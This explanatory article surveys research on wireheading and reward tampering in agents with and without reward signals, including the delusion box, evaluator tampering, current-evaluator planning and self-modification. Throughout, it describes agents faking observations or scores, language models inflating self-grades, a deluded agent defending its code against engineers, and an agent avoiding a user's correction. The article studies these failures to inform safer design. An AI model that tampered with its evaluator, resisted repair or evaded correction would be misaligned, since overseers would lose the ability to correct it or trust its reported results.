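# Whether wireheading and reward tampering threaten agents with no reward channel

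## What wireheading is, and what it means to have no reward channel

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is when an agent acts directly on the mechanism that measures its success, raising the measure without doing the intended task. Most writing on the subject concerns reinforcement learners, programs that receive a number called the reward and learn to get more of it. A capable enough learner might find it easier to tamper with this number than to do the task. But many AI designs receive no such number, including planners that score imagined futures, predictors that just try to match data, and assistants that try to work out what a person wants. Can these designs fail in the same way?

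### The rat and the bar

The idea of wireheading comes from an experiment that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains. The discovery was partly an accident. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was a psychologist with little experience of surgery, and that the electrode in his first rat landed well forward of the midbrain, where he had aimed it. The rat kept going back to wherever it had last received a shock.

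Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes Olds's description of what followed. Left alone with the bar, a rat stimulated itself about once every five seconds. Another test used a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and current halfway down one of them. A rat that had gone 24 hours without eating ran to the halfway point and stopped there, never reaching the food. Some retellings, including Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), add that the rats kept pressing until it killed them. But in Olds's account, when the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) credits the word "wireheading" to Larry Niven's novels, in which addicts run wires into their pleasure centres.

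### The reward observed and the reward intended

At each step, a reinforcement learner takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function converts some information about the new state into a number. The learner adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it expects over time. The reward channel is the path by which a number computed outside the agent's decision procedure reaches the agent as the quantity to maximise or learn from.

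In a real machine, something has to compute the reward, though textbooks usually say only that it comes from "the environment". Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that even the score of a board game must be stored in a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with enough access could alter. Researchers call an agent embedded when its own hardware and code are part of the world it acts on, so that its actions can change them.

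This opens a gap between two quantities. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which would lead it to do the job its designers had in mind. One of their examples is a small grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The agent observes this reward:

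observed reward = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended weights are *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. But the agent can flip each weight between −1 and +1 by standing on that weight's tile on the grid. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1, then collects both diamonds and rocks.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof of when manipulation yields more reward than honest work. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action is always available and always yields an observed reward of 1, and that honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. An honest step then earns at most *r* now and, at best, the maximum reward from then on. A manipulating step earns 1 now and the same maximum afterwards, so manipulation is ahead by at least 1 − *r*, however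 much the agent discounts the future. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the practical question is when they hold.

Africa and Ting let small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward. On a summarising task, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. When an outside grader set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. In a third condition, the model still graded itself but the grade had no effect on reward. Its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Control of the reward therefore made the inflation much worse, but was not its only source.

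### Hacking, tampering, wireheading

People use these three words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. The differences matter once reward drops out of the picture.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking, the broadest of these terms, as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up, and so makes messes to clean. The reward function works exactly as written, without any interference from the robot, but it describes the job badly.

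Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by a reward-driven agent on the reward process, meaning the reward function, its inputs, or the feedback that trains it. Whether the influence is inappropriate depends on what the designers intended, so the mechanics alone don't determine it. The agent that flips the weights in the grid world is tampering, but it can also change them as the designers intended, by visiting a user who sets them correctly.

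In wireheading, the agent also leaves its task undone, whereas the agent in the grid world still brings in some diamonds. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

Other authors define these terms differently. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), split reward hacking into reward gaming (the cleaning robot) and reward tampering. The forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* was written because people use the word for several subtly different things. Under the definitions above, an agent with no reward cannot commit reward tampering, but this is true by definition and is no reason to think the agent is safe. It could still wirehead, because the definition of wireheading mentions only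 a mechanism that measures success, and an agent can have one without having a reward.

### Four designs without the signal

A planner has a world model, which represents how the world is and how it responds to actions. The planner uses this model to simulate various courses of action, scores each imagined outcome before acting, and carries out the plan with the best score. The plan it chooses can depend heavily on whether it scores an imagined future with its current scoring program or with the one it would have by then.

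A predictor takes an input and outputs a forecast. During training, an algorithm adjusts the predictor to reduce the error between its forecasts and recorded data. This error resembles a reward, since both are numbers from outside the predictor that drive learning. But the records are normally fixed before the forecast is made, so the forecast cannot change the data it is compared with.

The third design infers its goal from people. It starts with a range of candidate goals and treats human choices, corrections or ratings, which are its goal data, as evidence about which one is right. It picks the action with the best expected result, averaged over the goals it still considers possible. It uses a person's rating the way someone uses a thermometer reading to find out whether it is cold.

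Finally, in active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, an agent stores its goal as a preference prior. This is a probability distribution that gives high probability to the states or observations the agent is meant to bring about. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when the outcomes it predicts are closer to that distribution and when it expects the plan to resolve more of its uncertainty.

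None of these agents receives a reward, but each has a measuring process in or around it. For the planner, this is an evaluator, a physically implemented program or circuit that scores outcomes or plans, whether or not anything delivers the score as reward. An agent could change the evaluator itself (evaluator tampering) or give an intact evaluator false information about the world (input tampering). It could also find plans that an unaltered evaluator scores too highly. This is called evaluator error exploitation, and it resembles what the cleaning robot did, except that it involves no reward. It requires no tampering.

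Yampolskiy describes an old example of the first kind, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries, partly by rewriting its own rules and goals. Lenat sometimes found it idle in the morning. Overnight it had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then it had avoided errors by doing nothing. On another occasion, one of its rules gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other successful rules. Eurisko received no reward from outside. Lenat fixed the problem by putting the scoring code where the program could not modify it. These are two anecdotes about one unusual system, which Yampolskiy treats as proofs of concept, but they are enough to show that the failure can occur without a reward channel.

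### Hibbard's substitute for the rat

In a one-page note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Bill Hibbard argues that an agent without a reward signal can have no precise analogue of the rat's behaviour. The rat's action raised its reward, but such an agent has nothing that corresponds to the current in the wire.

The delusion box is an imagined device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it likes. A reinforcement learner receives its reward among its observations, so it could use the box to show itself a high reward, which would be exactly analogous to a rat stimulating the reward center of its own brain. An agent without a reward could also use the box, as long as it observes something. Hibbard therefore considered the box the natural way to extend wireheading to agents in general.

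He then recommended agents that define their goals over their world model, and compared them with himself. He avoids methamphetamine because he foresees that it would stop him caring about his health and his family, and he judges that future by what he cares about now. Such an agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replied that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

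Hibbard makes his extension conditional ("if we accept" the box), which matters because the box covers only input tampering. Eurisko changed what counted as success without falsifying its information about the world. An agent could be indifferent to the box and still change what counts as success.

### A causal test

More generally, an agent has an incentive to tamper with something only if its actions can change that thing and the change raises the score it uses to choose actions. A planner that can repaint its own casing has no incentive to do so, because its score doesn't depend on the paint. A chess program's score does depend on the rules of chess, but the program has no incentive to tamper with them because none of its moves can change them.

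*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this exact using diagrams whose arrows represent causal influence. Let D be the agent's decision and U its utility, the quantity it maximises. Suppose X took the value it would have under a different decision *d*, while the actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, this substitution would change the expected value of U for some *d*. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from D through X to U. The definition does not require U to arrive as a reward, so the test also applies to planners and the rest.

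They apply the framework to a university that predicts applicants' grades with a model whose utility is accuracy. In their diagram, the prediction affects accuracy but not the grade, so the predictor has no incentive to change how students perform. This conclusion would no longer hold if students saw their predicted grades and gave up.

The test can rule out an incentive when there is no path, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The test also concerns what the best available policy would gain rather than what a particular system will do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates such incentives from intention, meaning an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

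Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, shows how far agents' behaviour can depart from their incentives. The agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they earned extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs". One action reset all the needs at once. Relief could earn at most 0.75 per episode, and in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that finished the task earned more than that. The agents therefore had no incentive to abandon the task, and an ideal agent would press the reset once or twice for a small gain and still finish. Yet with the reset available, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour stayed close to random.

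### Removing, moving and renaming a risk

The same test can be used to judge a redesign. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts to a user and is scored by clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has a possible incentive to make the user more predictable, for instance by stirring up strong emotions. The proposed fix is to score the system by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. This removes the incentive by breaking the path from changes in the user's opinions to the score.

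But if the recommender's posts shape the data on which engineers later retrain the click model, the recommender can influence the model through that data. Moving the risk there may still be progress, since engineers may find a dataset easier to guard than a person's opinions. If instead the recommender can't influence the model but the model overrates certain posts, a recommender that searches hard will find those posts, and a redesign that only blocks tampering won't prevent this.

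Renaming changes the vocabulary but leaves the arrows in the diagram unchanged. Engineers could take the original recommender, call the shortfall in clicks a "cost", and describe the system as a planner that minimises cost and receives no reward. The system would still have the same incentive to influence its user's opinions.

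## The delusion box: goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave the first formal treatment of whether an agent without a reward would corrupt its own inputs. They imagined four idealised agents, each with a delusion box, and worked out which would use it. One was a reinforcement learner. The other three, which had no reward, were a goal-seeker, a prediction-seeker that tries to predict its observations correctly, and a knowledge-seeker that tries to learn as much as it can. Ring and Orseau concluded that only the knowledge-seeker would avoid constant use of the box. As GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about reinforcement learners, so the main novelty was the analysis of agents without a reward.

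### One agent with four utility functions

All four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, *h*. The environment is some computer program, but the agent doesn't know which one. It starts with a prior, ρ, that gives every possible program a probability, and it discards each program that would have produced different observations. AIXI's own prior gives a program of *n* bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments get more weight. The symbol ρ(*h*) stands for the total prior probability of the programs that remain.

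The agent also has a utility function *u*, which scores histories, and a horizon function *w*, which determines how much the score at each future step counts. It then looks ahead through every possible future:

value of an action = sum over possible observations of (probability of the observation) × (value of the resulting history)

value of a history = *w* × *u*(history) + value of the best next action

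The agent takes the action with the highest value. Nobody could build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. But only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so AIXI is useful for working out what that strategy would be.

The four agents differ only in *u* and *w*:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next *m* steps, equally |
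| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(*h*) | Only the step exactly *m* steps ahead |

The reinforcement learner receives its score from outside, while the other agents compute theirs from the history. Unlike an ordinary predictor, which only issues forecasts, the prediction-seeker chooses actions that can make its future observations easier to predict.

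The knowledge-seeker's utility rises when an observation rules out some programs, because ρ(*h*) shrinks, so the agent does best by choosing actions whose results will rule out as many as possible. Suppose the remaining programs have a total probability of 1. If they all predict the same outcome for an action, it rules out nothing and scores −1. If they split evenly between two outcomes, half the probability remains either way, for a score of −0.5. If they split 90 to 10, the expected score is −(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.82. The agent therefore prefers the action whose result it can least predict.

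### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The box is a function *d*. When the inner environment produces an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). The agent writes *d*, since each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an action on the inner environment. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program.

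The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have these two parts and has to learn this by exploring. *P* is the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for *P* to be as high as their arguments require.

The delusion box is meant to represent any short circuit that a capable agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. A cruder example would be a robot taping a photograph over its own camera.

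### Why the reward learner and the goal-seeker use it

The reinforcement learner can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *r* be the average reward it expects without the box. If the box exists, cheating earns 1 per step, so cheating is worth at least *P*. Honest work earns *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). Cheating is therefore better once

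*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. With an average reward of 0.9, the threshold rises to 91% because the agent has less to gain. These are upper limits, since the calculation assumes the lowest possible reward for using the box and the highest possible reward for not using it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demo of agents like these, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

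The goal-seeker has no reward to fake, but it can fake the observations that count as success. Imagine a robot whose goal is to see a cup of coffee on the table in three consecutive camera frames. Making the coffee takes 10 actions, while feeding itself fake frames takes 3. Because each step counts half as much as the one before, success after *n* steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. If *f* is the number of faked observations it needs and *l* is the number of real actions, the box is worth at least *P* × 2^(−*f*) and the honest route at most 2^(−*l*). The agent uses the box once

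*P* > 2^(*f* − *l*).

For the coffee robot this is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, so it would try the box even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that the box existed.

This threshold is low mainly because the discount is steep. If each step counted 99% as much as the one before, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, and the robot would have to be nearly certain. If making the coffee took only three actions, the box would offer no advantage. Real and fake success both have a utility of 1, so the goal-seeker uses the box only because it is quicker. That makes its incentive more fragile than the reward learner's, although many worthwhile goals take longer to achieve than to fake.

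### Why the prediction-seeker blinds itself

The complexity of the real world is a problem for the prediction-seeker. Each wrong prediction rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so identifying a program with prior probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* mistakes. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but all the environments containing a delusion box have a combined probability of 1/8. The agent would make about 100 mistakes in learning exactly which world it is in, but only about 3 in learning that this world contains a box.

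Once the agent assigns more than half of the remaining probability to worlds with a box, it programs the box to show it something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. From then on it predicts perfectly and learns nothing about the world.

In Ring and Orseau's setting, the delusion box saves the prediction-seeking agent only a limited number of errors. The environment is a fixed program, so without the box the agent would learn to predict it after about 100 mistakes and then make no more. In a world with genuine randomness, the errors would never stop, so the box would be much more useful to the agent.

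Ring and Orseau compare the reward learner's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. It only has to falsify one number and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have no separate number to falsify, so they must replace the observations themselves. Removing the reward channel does not protect these two agents, and it makes their delusion more complete.

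### Why the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves it alone

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box, because it wrote the box's program and can predict what the box will show. With the same numbers as before, setting the box to display zeros may rule out worlds that have no box. But those zeros are certain in every world that has a box, so ρ(*h*) can never fall below 1/8. By observing the inner environment instead, the agent can push ρ(*h*) down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), so it scores at most −0.125 with the box but can get close to 0, the best possible score, by exploring.

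The causal test in *Agent Incentives* implies that all four agents could have an incentive to interfere with their observations. But the kind of interference that satisfies the other three lowers the knowledge-seeker's score. The knowledge-seeker is protected by what it maximises, since having no reward would not have been enough.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, which leaves room for some use. For instance, a program that swapped black and white in every image would do no harm, because the agent could swap them back. Their claim is also about an optimal version of the agent, which already knows the true environment when it works out the consequences of its actions. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) gives some support for this by proving that such an agent's behaviour becomes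 optimal in the long run for a certain class of horizon functions.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of the paper, the agents are immortal, so they risk nothing by ignoring the world. In the second half, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. (In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the environment could only read the code.) An infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code. They removed this last separation between agent and environment in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where they warned that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something might alter its computer or memory.

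For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which the reinforcement learner's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zeros. The agent can fake a reward of 1 at every step with the original code but gets 0 with the simpleton's. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility, and the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically. Ring and Orseau think this holds more generally under reasonable conditions, and they expect the learning agent to come to behave the same way.

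So the deluded reward learner would fake its reward but keep watching the world for threats to its code and act against them, rather than sit idle. The same reasoning gives it a motive to stop an engineer who tries to repair it.

A survival agent may still be poorly informed, however. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a particular action. Once the agent thinks the action is likely enough to cause this, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

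The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict between using the box and surviving, because the box blinds them and they may need to see to stay alive. Ring and Orseau leave the goal-seeker's behaviour partly open, because it depends on the goal. It might first find a safe place, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless that looks too dangerous. The conflict is worse for the prediction-seeker, which will make some prediction errors in learning almost anything useful about the world.

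The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it can't choose its actions intelligently without it, and the threat makes it more cautious about exploring. But to get high utility, it still has to observe things it couldn't predict, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

### Two assumptions behind the arguments

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) similarly describes their arguments as formal in style but incomplete as proofs.

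Ring and Orseau assume that *P* becomes high enough for the agents to use the box, but an agent may not explore enough for that to happen. Hibbard writes that exploring can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1, but an agent that maximises expected utility explores only while exploring seems worthwhile. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey with experiments, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note that AIXI does not in general explore enough to behave optimally, even in the long run. A reinforcement learner with an average reward of 0.9 might keep to its routine and never become 91% sure that a box exists. Limited exploration is not much of a safeguard, though, because designers usually try to make agents explore more.

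The definition of the goal matters more. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker checks its goal only against its observations. An agent that can give itself any observations it likes can satisfy any goal of this kind, almost by construction. The same is true of a reward that arrives as part of an observation. The result is best read as a warning about goals defined on observations, and it doesn't necessarily apply to goals defined in other ways.

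The general framework does not require this choice. A utility function takes the whole history as input, including the agent's actions and therefore every program it has sent to the box. In principle, a designer could write one that gives no credit for observations that passed through a tampered box, but the designer would need to know which actions tamper with it. Hibbard's remedy of defining goals over the world model also uses the agent's actions, because the agent learns that model from both its actions and its observations.

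### Hooked on noise

The knowledge-seeker also has a weakness unrelated to the delusion box. Suppose it can either toss a fair coin or open a sealed envelope that contains the word "heads" or "tails". Each possible sequence of tosses corresponds to a different program, so every toss rules out half of the remaining probability. The first look inside the envelope does the same, but looking again rules out nothing. After 20 tosses, ρ(*h*) has shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value, and an agent with utility −ρ(*h*) has an incentive to keep tossing. But if it already knew the coin was fair, it has learned nothing useful, even about the coin.

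This is evaluator error exploitation, because the utility function counts randomness as knowledge. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that seeking unpredictable observations is equivalent to seeking information in deterministic worlds. In worlds with randomness, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by the noise.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proposed a version called KL-KSA that does not treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape. Aslanides and colleagues give its utility function, which is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

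utility = uncertainty before the observation − uncertainty after it

Here uncertainty means entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Opening the envelope reduces it by one bit. Tossing a coin the agent knows is fair does not reduce it, because heads and tails are equally likely in every environment the agent still considers possible.

Aslanides and colleagues compared KL-KSA with two agents that seek unpredictable observations, one of which had the same form of utility as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker. They tested the agents in a 10 × 10 maze with one tile that gave random rewards. When the agents knew the maze's layout but not the tile's location, the tile's rewards were all they couldn't predict once they had found it. The two noise-prone agents stayed on the tile, while KL-KSA, with nothing more to learn, wandered at random and explored slightly more. When the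 agents also had to learn the layout, KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one run shown in the paper, it came across the tile early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. These are small demonstrations with agents that planned only six steps ahead, but the results match the theory's predictions.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains why the knowledge-seeker prefers the real world to the delusion box, but assumes that the box can't generate random observations. A box with a true random number generator would give the original knowledge-seeker an endless supply of noise, so the agent would have the same reason to use the box as it has to keep tossing the coin. KL-KSA should have no such reason, since it would learn nothing about the world from the box's random numbers.

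Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objected that its utility function is very specialised, whereas people will want to build agents for many different purposes. He also argued that it could still take harmful actions to learn more. In his general account, capable agents gain from extra sensors, secrecy and control over other agents, and a knowledge-seeking agent would too. He suggested a more limited role, in which an agent would use the knowledge-seeker's utility function during training, while it learned a model of its environment, and then switch to a different utility function defined on that model.

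## A planner that can rewrite the program that scores its plans

A delusion box alters an agent's observations. Eurisko instead got its easy successes by changing what counted as success, and a planner might do the same. The program that evaluates its plans is stored in physical memory, and the planner may be able to modify that memory through its actions.

Suppose a planner controls a robot that delivers diamonds, and its evaluator prints the number delivered. The planner compares two plans. Under one, the robot delivers three diamonds. Under the other, it delivers none and overwrites the evaluator with a program that always prints 100. The planner has an accurate world model and predicts both outcomes correctly, so its choice depends on how it turns a predicted outcome into a score:

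| How the planner scores a plan | Deliver three diamonds | Overwrite the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the evaluator will print afterwards | 3 | 100 |
| Give the predicted outcome to the evaluator it has now | 3 | 0 |

In current-evaluator planning, an agent scores every imagined future with the evaluator it has now, even a future in which a different evaluator has replaced it. If the current evaluator is a program that counts diamonds, the agent will deliver diamonds, because overwriting the program produces none. An agent that instead ranks plans by predicting the score its evaluator will output will overwrite the evaluator.

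Neither planner receives a reward, but the one that predicts its printout has the same incentive to tamper as a reinforcement learner, because its actions affect the future evaluator, which affects the score it uses to choose between plans. In current-evaluator planning, the future evaluator does not affect that score.

### Using a program and mentioning it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes programmers who reward an agent by pressing a button. A capable agent would try to seize the button. The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards and punishes attempts to modify it, but the agent would still have a reason to seize the box. If the agent instead uses the box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, a plan to hack the box gets a low score, and the agent no longer has an incentive to hack it.

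Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. The planner that predicts its printout has a goal that mentions the evaluator, because the goal is a high number from whatever program occupies that place in memory. The current-evaluator planner uses the evaluator, so its goal is diamonds. This change solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

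Everitt and colleagues point out that the evaluator an agent uses for a decision exists before the action, so the action can't influence it. By the time the robot could overwrite anything, the planner has already computed the scores and made its choice. One reader of Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a forum post about agents whose goals can change, overlooked this order of events when doubting that any such change could help. The reader argued that every physical machine must compute some internal measure to select its behaviour, and that a machine built to maximise that measure will alter it if it can.

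### From the Gödel machine to current-evaluator planning

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing an agent called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility as measured by its current utility function. To install the program that prints 100, a diamond collector would have to prove that doing so leads to more diamonds. No sound proof of that exists if the change just makes the agent stop collecting them.

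In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a more general design, the observation-utility maximiser. Its utility function scores a complete history of actions and observations, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score under its current function. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey argued that such an agent could change its function but would usually have no reason to, because doing so would be unlikely to raise its score under the current one. For the same reason, it would not deceive its future self by altering its memories.

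Dewey also argued that the agent would not tamper with its sensors, but this requires a more carefully designed utility function. The history would contain evidence of the tampering, and the function would have to discount the affected observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also scores histories, but it checks only whether its observations match the goal, so it uses the delusion box. Scoring plans with the present function protects that function from the agent but doesn't ensure that it can distinguish false observations from true ones, which is why Hibbard wanted to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead.

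Hibbard formalized the argument about self-modification. His agent can replace its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, but does so only if the replacement has a strictly higher expected value under the agent's current utility function. He proved that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or how it discounts the future.

Everitt and colleagues call the approach current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They express it as a change to one index in a sum. Let *k* be the present step and *t* any future step:

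standard learner's objective = sum over *t* of (state at *t*, scored by the evaluator installed at *t*)

current-evaluator objective = sum over *t* of (state at *t*, scored by the evaluator installed at *k*)

This design was presented as one for reinforcement learners. But the agent no longer tries to maximise the rewards it will actually receive, so the same design works for a planner with no reward channel.

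### Which self will carry out the plan?

If a plan changes the evaluator, the agent will choose its later actions with the new one. A planner can take this into account or ignore it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguish three types of agent:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Who it expects to choose later actions | Result |
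|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present or its changed self | Seeks an easier utility function |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self | Avoids harmful changes |

Another reader of Heinisch's post gave an example that separates them. An agent sends a message, A or B, and later sends another. The agent knows that a program will replace its scoring rule between the two messages.

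| Messages sent | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent sends A and then B, and gets a new score of 10. An ignorant agent sends A because it expects to send A again, but it sends B once the rule has changed, and gets an original score of −1. A realistic agent foresees that it will send B the second time whatever it does now, so it sends B both times and gets an original score of 1.

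Heinisch had tentatively preferred an agent close to the hedonistic type, which maximises the utility it will experience at each later step. She acknowledged that this agent might accept a bargain that gave it maximum utility forever but turned it into a program that always takes the same action. It would accept if the promised utility outweighed the loss measured by its current utility function. The reader who proposed the realistic alternative pointed out that a realistic agent would refuse, because it evaluates the future with its current utility function.

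### What each agent does with a chess program

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a result about each type. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If playing honestly yields an average of 0.5 per step, the total is 5, so a hedonistic agent gains 5 by typing the command. The paper proves that, for such an agent, installing a function that always returns 1 is optimal in every environment. The agent can then make any chess moves. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep using its new utility function, and it may be hard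 to stop.

The ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, because it expects its present self to choose every later action in both. It has no incentive to change its utility function, but it could do so by accident. In another of the paper's examples, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Designers are likely to build ignorant agents if they assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world.

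The realistic agent sees that its changed self would have no reason to play well. If careless moves would average 0.1 per step under the original function, the command is worth 1 and honest play is worth 5, so the agent keeps its utility function. The proof generalises this reasoning. If a new policy would do worse, by the original function, after some observation that the agent thinks possible, installing it has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent won't do it. The policy it keeps or installs is therefore as good as the original, and the same argument applies at the next step.

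The theorem shows that any optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, if it makes any, such as rewriting the agent's code to run faster. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might discourage useful improvements. Hibbard's weaker theorem showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true for ignorant agents.

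But "safe" here means only that the agent keeps performing well as measured by its original utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since they define its values as expected utility under that function. If the function is bad, the agent will preserve it. The result also doesn't cover input tampering. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report wins.

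### Rocks, diamonds and the user

Everitt and colleagues used their grid world to show why planning around a change of goal can be a problem. The weights for rocks and diamonds wrongly favour rocks at first. The user corrects them if the agent steps on the user's tile, but the agent can also flip them itself using the weight tiles. The designers want the agent to accept the correction, leave the weight tiles alone, and gather diamonds.

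The standard learner, as before, sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

The other two agents use current-evaluator planning, so at the start both score every future with weights that favour rocks. One of them, like the realistic agent, takes changes to its goal into account when it plans. It predicts that after a visit to the user it would start gathering diamonds, which its present weights don't favour, so it avoids the user and the weight tiles and gathers rocks. This prevents the user from correcting the weights, even though the agent hasn't tampered with them directly.

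The agent that ignores changes to its goal makes its plans as if its present weights would guide all its later actions. It predicts the same future whether or not it visits the user, so it has no reason to avoid a visit. Once the user corrects the weights, the agent plans with the new ones and gathers diamonds as intended.

This agent has no reason to seek correction either. It meets the user because the user is directly below its starting tile, which has a wall on the right. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent could keep gathering rocks indefinitely.

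The agent that ignores changes is designed much like the ignorant agent, whose indifference Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated as a source of accidents. Here, though, the same indifference leaves the user free to correct the agent. A designer could give this agent an accurate world model, including the fact that its weights can change, and still have it choose actions as if they won't.

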